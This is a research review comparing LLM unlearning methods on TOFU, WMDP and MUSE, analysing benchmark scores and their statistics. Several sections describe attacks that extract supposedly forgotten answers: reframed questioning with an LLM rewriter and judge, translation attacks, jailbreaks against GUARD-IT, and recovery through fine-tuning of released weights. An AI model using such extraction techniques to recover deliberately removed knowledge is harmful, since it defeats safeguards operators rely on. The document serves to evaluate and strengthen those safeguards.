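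Few research groups can spend 2,000 GPU-hours on baselines. Yang and colleagues' tuning on TOFU took far less, about 150 GPU-hours for seven runs of each of seven methods on six models. Their mixing procedure reduced computation by about 70% on TOFU and 60% on WMDP and MUSE, because it trains two models instead of seven or six, respectively, and then evaluates six to eight mixtures. A fixed budget of nine runs, as in Shkabrii and colleagues' smaller test, is also feasible.

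### Weak and missing opponents

Even a careful search can produce a misleading ranking if the baselines are weak. The pruning method MANU, which deletes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, beat gradient difference on an earlier benchmark that used shared settings. After Chew and colleagues tuned both methods, gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, while MANU came sixth and fifth. Wang and colleagues likewise found that gradient difference and KL minimisation became competitive with newer methods once they tuned the retain weight.

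NPO came last on both models in Chew and colleagues' comparison, but they describe it without a retain term, which gradient difference includes by definition. Since a retain loss helped NPO so much on TOFU, its last place may be due more to the missing term than to its forget loss. An experiment can separate the two effects by combining the same retain term with several forget losses. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, test their addition in this way. They train a small scorer that gives more weight to tokens containing the forgotten fact, and add it to DPO, NPO, SimNPO and a bounded form of gradient ascent. The scorer improved the balance of forgetting and retention with all four, so its benefit does not depend on using one particular method.

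Comparisons also tend to leave out model editing, which changes specific facts by adjusting a small part of the weights. This is a serious gap, because a method that can replace one fact, such as an author's genre, while preserving everything else does much of what unlearning requires. A researcher could replace the fact with "I don't know". Chew and colleagues include MANU as an example of model editing, but it removes neurons and does not write a new answer.

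LUNAR, by Shen and colleagues, is the closest substitute for a standard editing method in these comparisons. It adjusts a single weight matrix in one layer so that questions about the forget set produce the internal state in which the model normally says it can't answer. In Yang and colleagues' tuned comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, LUNAR scored 7.4 for the quality of its replies to forget questions, against 4.4 for NPO and 0.05 for gradient difference. It also had a higher combined score for erasing and retention than either. Its success is a good reason to test standard editing methods, though they would probably suit single facts better than whole books or fields of knowledge.

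## Prompting and weight changes tested on the same model

Comparisons that tune weight-based methods carefully usually leave out prompts, so they can't show whether a prompt would have done as well. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested both kinds of method on one model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied each method to the resulting model. ICUL and SPUL act through the prompt, while NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the weights.

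### Six methods, three forget sets, four scores

Gupta and colleagues scored every method with the OpenUnlearning code. They report forget quality, model utility, the average truth ratio on the forget set, and PrivLeak. An average truth ratio closer to 1 means more forgetting. PrivLeak is a membership test score whose ideal value is 0.

| Split and score | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU | SPUL | ICUL |
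|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%: forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| 1%: model utility | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.228 | 0.445 |
| 1%: truth ratio | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.683 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| 1%: PrivLeak | 29.4 | 4.3 | −5.4 | −29.9 | −22.9 | −25.4 |
| 5%: forget quality | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.466 | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| 5%: model utility | 0.487 | 0.479 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.230 | 0.445 |
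| 5%: truth ratio | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.702 | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| 5%: PrivLeak | 11.8 | −8.1 | −12.4 | −10.4 | 14.2 | −17.2 |
| 10%: forget quality | 0.942 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.581 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 10%: model utility | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.228 | 0.445 |
| 10%: truth ratio | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.718 |
| 10%: PrivLeak | 7.9 | −1.1 | −12.3 | 15.2 | 12.9 | −16.6 |

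All four weight-based methods pass TOFU's threshold of 0.05 for forget quality on every split. ICUL passes on the two smaller splits and SPUL only on the smallest. Gupta and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods collapse as the forget set grows.

The prompts also reduced utility more than the weight changes did, even though they leave the weights alone. ICUL's utility is lower than every weight-based method's, and SPUL's is about half of theirs. This suggests that the prompts were also used on questions about other subjects. A filter that attached them only to questions about forgotten authors might have avoided most of the loss.

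Gupta and colleagues don't report the original model's utility, so the size of each loss is uncertain. Turani and colleagues measured a utility of 0.67 for a different TOFU checkpoint of the same Llama model. If Gupta and colleagues' checkpoint started at a similar level, the weight-based methods reduced its utility by about a quarter, ICUL by a third and SPUL by two thirds.

PrivLeak and truth ratio, the other two scores, don't separate the prompt methods from the methods that change weights. On the 1% split, NPO and RMU are further from the ideal PrivLeak value than both prompt methods. On the 10% split, AltPO, RMU, SPUL and ICUL are all 12 to 17 points from it. The truth ratios are nearly the same for all six methods, except for ICUL's 0.492 on the 5% split. That value is hard to explain, since ICUL scores 0.712 and 0.718 on the other two splits.

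### Whether prompts get worse as the forget set grows

Scores from different splits are not comparable because forget quality falls as the number of questions rises. The next table shows the gaps between the two cumulative curves, which this report calculated from the paper's published p-values. The last row gives the average gap between two independent samples from the same distribution.

| | 1% split (40 questions) | 5% split (200 questions) | 10% split (400 questions) |
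|---|---|---|---|
| ICUL | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| SPUL | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| NPO | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| AltPO | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| Chance | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

ICUL's gap is almost the same on the 5% and 10% splits, but its forget quality drops from 0.088 to 0.006 because the 10% split has twice as many questions. Its gap of 0.20 on the smallest split is close to what chance would produce with 40 questions, so it is weak evidence of how well ICUL worked there. A true gap of about 0.12 on all three splits would fit these results. SPUL's measured gap even shrinks as the forget set grows.

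Turani and colleagues likewise attribute part of the drop in their forget quality scores on the 5% split to the test's greater statistical power.

The other scores don't collapse either. From the 1% split to the 10% split, the utility of both prompt methods stays the same, their truth ratios barely change, and their PrivLeak values get closer to zero.

There is also no obvious reason why a larger forget set would make this version of ICUL worse. Gupta and colleagues describe a prompt that contains correct retain examples and an incorrect answer to the forget question being asked. If they built it separately for each question, its length doesn't depend on how many authors the model has to forget. The original ICUL put every forget example into the prompt, so a larger forget set could well have harmed it. SPUL uses one fixed set of vectors for all the forgotten authors, so a decline is more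 plausible there, but these p-values are not evidence of one.

A better test would draw 40 questions at random from each forget set, calculate forget quality on those, and repeat the draw many times. Any remaining decline would then come from the methods.

The difference between method families within each split is more convincing, because every method answered the same number of questions. On the 10% split, ICUL's gap is twice RMU's and four times AltPO's. The evidence is much weaker on the 1% split, where ICUL's gap corresponds to 8 of the 40 questions and RMU's to 6.

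NPO, SimNPO and AltPO have gaps below the chance level on every split. This is possible because the test treats the two sets of truth ratios as independent samples, even though both models answer the same questions. A question with a high truth ratio in one model often has a high one in the other, which brings the curves closer together. A forget quality of 0.99 is therefore not much better evidence of removal than one of 0.5.

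Results from a filter are also evidence against a general collapse. After Pan and Wang added refusal rules for all three TOFU splits, their filter still flagged 97.5% of the questions in the smallest split. In a longer test with 20 successive requests, the refusal rate for earlier requests hardly changed. Their system selects a few relevant rules for each question, so most of the forget set never enters the prompt.

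### The prompt methods' own metrics

Gupta and colleagues also measured the prompt methods' accuracy on the forget and retain sets, the kind of metric the original papers used. SPUL's forget accuracy was 64.1%, 60.2% and 59.5% on the three splits, while its forget quality fell from 0.266 to 0.001. ICUL showed a similar contrast. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the original metrics make prompt methods look much more effective than they are.

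The comparison is hard to interpret because accuracy and forget quality have no common scale, and only forget quality falls when a tester asks more questions.

Even by its own metrics, SPUL failed to forget selectively on TOFU, although it had succeeded on film reviews. Its accuracy on the retain set was about 61%, roughly the same as on the authors it should have forgotten.

### Recovery under hostile questioning

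Gupta and colleagues also tried to extract the forgotten answers from the four models with changed weights. They asked the 40 questions of the 1% split in eight kinds of reframing, or 320 attempts per model. They used a second language model to rewrite and retry questions that had failed. A third, trained as a judge, scored how much of the reference answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

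| | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

In the experiment described in Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), unlearning lowered the recovery rate by at most 15 percentage points. The researchers describe this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. A headline for the post refers to models "told to forget", but all the models in this experiment were trained to forget rather than instructed to.

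At least some of the answers must have come from memory, because a model that had never seen these invented authors could hardly have guessed them. An NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his style, and an AltPO model named the literary prize that another author had won.

Other successes are weaker evidence. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from his name. The paper also counts the statement that he is male as a recovery.

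The study doesn't report how often the same attacks would get correct answers from a retrained model, which would show how much of the recovery comes from guessing. If a retrained model scored 60%, NPO would have covered about half the distance between the original and the retrained model, but only about a fifth if the retrained model scored 10%.

The judge also makes mistakes. One person checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In two of the others, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak. One of these replies gave an author's parents the wrong occupations but scored 0.74, probably because it had the same sentence structure as the right answer. In the last case, the judge missed a real leak, scoring it 0.19, just below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies to cover different methods and attacks, so the seven agreements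 are not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

The reported correlation between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L is 0.92. This doesn't rule out the error with the parents' occupations, because ROUGE-L scores also rise with shared wording when the facts are wrong.

The questions that leaked most differed from method to method. The judge's scores for any two methods were only weakly correlated, with coefficients from −0.02 to 0.29. The methods may hide different facts, or much of the variation may be noise in the attacks and the judge. Repeating the attacks on the same model would show which explanation is better.

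Translating the questions recovered far less. Across seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, the threshold for a leak in this test. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The test may have missed correct answers, especially in languages that share few words with the reference answers, because ROUGE-L measures shared wording and the researchers did not check the threshold against human judgement.

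The experiment does not compare the robustness of the families. Gupta and colleagues left out ICUL and SPUL because both methods had forget quality close to zero on the larger splits. But they ran the attacks only on the 1% split, where both methods had passed the threshold. The study included no filters. Wang and colleagues' earlier attacks on ICUL suggest that it would have leaked too, but they don't show whether it would have leaked more than NPO.

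Turani and colleagues attacked their own inference-time method, GUARD-IT, with seven kinds of jailbreak. The models' replies scored 0.37 on ROUGE-L against the forgotten answers, compared with 0.63 without GUARD-IT. They did not test the weight-based methods this way, so the result doesn't show which family resists jailbreaks better.

Even among weight-based methods, the ranking depends on the test. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried to extract hazardous knowledge from models unlearned with five methods. Some methods that performed similarly on direct questions differed widely under attack. RMU resisted extraction best on biology, although it had leaked the most in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Part of its resistance may come from damage to the model. On Llama-3-8B, RMU reduced accuracy on safe questions about neighbouring areas of biology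 from 100% to 26%, the lowest of the five methods.

### Different results on the same Llama model

Turani and colleagues include the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model in their experiments and also use the OpenUnlearning code. The table gives their results for model utility, forgetting and clean text, in that order. The forgetting score combines four measures of memorisation and rises as the model forgets, with the retrained model as the target. The clean-text score is a classifier's estimate that the answers to forget questions are not gibberish.

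| | 1% split | 5% split |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 / 0.02 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.04 / 0.86 |
| Retrained model | 0.67 / 0.62 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.65 / 0.92 |
| ICUL | 0.63 / 0.01 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.03 / 0.87 |
| Refusal instruction behind a filter | 0.67 / 0.11 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.13 / 0.87 |
| ECO | 0.64 / 0.15 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.19 / 0.87 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.67 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.57 / 0.83 |
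| Gradient ascent | 0.67 / 0.41 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.08 |
| Gradient difference | 0.66 / 0.36 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 0.92 / 0.07 |
| DPO with a retain loss | 0.66 / 0.02 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.37 / 0.80 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.67 / 0.41 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.52 / 0.94 |

ICUL had no effect on forgetting in Turani and colleagues' test, although it came fairly close to the retrained model in Gupta and colleagues' results. The two teams used different prompts. Turani and colleagues included forget examples rewritten as generic text, while Gupta and colleagues used a wrong answer to the question itself. Both prompts differ from the method Pawelczyk and colleagues published, so neither result establishes how well the original ICUL works on TOFU.

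The results for NPO differ even more. On the 1% split, its forget quality was 0.919 in one study and 0.029 in the other, which correspond to gaps of 0.125 and 0.325. These two runs of NPO differ by more than twice as much as NPO and ICUL do in Gupta and colleagues' table.

The training settings probably explain much of the difference. NPO kept its full utility of 0.67 in the experiment with little forgetting, but only 0.50 in the one with strong forgetting. Gupta and colleagues may have trained for longer or with a higher learning rate, but they report neither setting. The teams also started from different fine-tuned checkpoints.

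In Turani and colleagues' experiment, a larger forget set reduced the utility of the weight-based methods, while the methods that act at answer time kept nearly all of theirs. The number of updates explains part of this difference. With batches of 32, ten passes take about 12 updates on the 1% split and about 62 on the 5% split. A shorter run on the larger split would have done less damage, but might also have caused less forgetting.

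The difference was greater when requests arrived one after another. Turani and colleagues divided the 5% split into ten parts and unlearned them in turn. After all ten, GUARD-IT scored 0.61 on the harmonic mean of utility and forgetting, and RMU with a KL penalty scored 0.46, while NPO, gradient ascent and gradient difference scored zero. NPO had scored 0.51 when it unlearned the whole split at once.

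This test favours GUARD-IT, which rebuilds its forget directions from all the texts collected so far. An operator who keeps those texts could also restart NPO from the original model after each request, and the last restart would be the same as unlearning the whole split at once. This would require more training but avoid accumulating damage over ten runs.

### Inference-time methods on other benchmarks

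GUARD-IT and RMU did about equally well on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Turani and colleagues used GUARD-IT to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. In RMU's published results, the same model scored 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions and lost 1.4 points on MMLU.

Pan and Wang found a much larger advantage for their filter on Llama-3-8B. The filter lowered biology accuracy from 69.7% to 25.6% and left MMLU accuracy at 60.6%. NPO lowered biology accuracy to 27.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 31.5%. This looks like a poor run of NPO, because Diamant and colleagues used it on a similar Llama model and lowered biology accuracy to 29.5% while keeping MMLU accuracy at 49.0%.

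Pan and Wang applied NPO to biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in turn, which probably caused some of the extra damage. Their filter also seems to have processed the test questions in advance. The filter still preserved more general knowledge than NPO did in either study, but its advantage is probably smaller than the one in their table.

Plain instructions have another weakness in models that reason before answering. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an instruction as a baseline, alongside gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training. In one example, the instruction tells the model to forget the novelist Stephen King, and the model writes in its reasoning that it "must avoid any reference to him". Anyone who can read the reasoning learns what the operator wanted to hide. A test that scores only the final answer would not detect this leak.

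### Correcting the model's predictions at answer time

EASE, the method proposed in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, combines training with a correction at answer time. It leaves the main model unchanged and trains two smaller assistants. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the retain examples closest to it. The compensation assistant learns only those close retain examples. For each possible next token, EASE combines the three models' logits:

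$$\ell_{\text{EASE}} = \ell_D-\beta^-\ell^-+\beta^+\ell^+$$

Here $\ell_D$ comes from the main model, $\ell^-$ from the deletion assistant and $\ell^+$ from the compensation assistant. The constants $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$ set the strength of the two corrections.

In an invented example with both constants equal to 1, the main model gives a forgotten genre a logit of 9 and a wrong genre a logit of 6. The deletion assistant gives them 6 and 2, and the compensation assistant gives both 1. Subtracting the deletion assistant's logits and adding the compensation assistant's leaves 4 and 5, so the wrong genre now scores slightly higher. For a similar author in the retain set, both assistants can produce the right answer. If each gives it a logit of 6, the two corrections cancel and the main model's logit stays at 9.

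The paper also proves a limit on methods that suppress answers, whether through a filter, a refusal or a change of weights. Suppose a retrained model would give a set of answers a total probability of $\rho$, and the method lowers it to at most $\alpha$. The resulting predictions then differ from the retrained model's by at least $\rho-\alpha$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. If a retrained model would guess "historical fiction" 20% of the time and a filter never allows it, the difference is at least 0.20. This is a problem only if the goal is to match the retrained model, and an operator who wants to keep a secret may prefer the filter.

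EASE had the best combined score in five of the six main TOFU settings. On questions that involve both forgotten and retained information, it leaked 22% less than ULD, an earlier method that also corrects logits with an assistant model. EASE leaves the main model's weights unchanged, but it has many of the same requirements as a weight-based method. An operator needs forget and retain data to train the assistants, access to the main model's logits, and enough compute to run all three models for every answer.

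### When the weights are public

Prompts and filters no longer protect the information once people can download the model. Weight changes stay in the downloaded copy, but further training often restores the information they had hidden.

*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports an exception. One round of further training recovered almost nothing from two versions of GPT-2 Medium that had been unlearned with NPO, but much more from models that had lost access to information only through ordinary training on other data. GPT-2 Medium is a small, old model, and the experiment covers only one unlearning method, so the result is weak evidence that NPO would protect a modern model after release.
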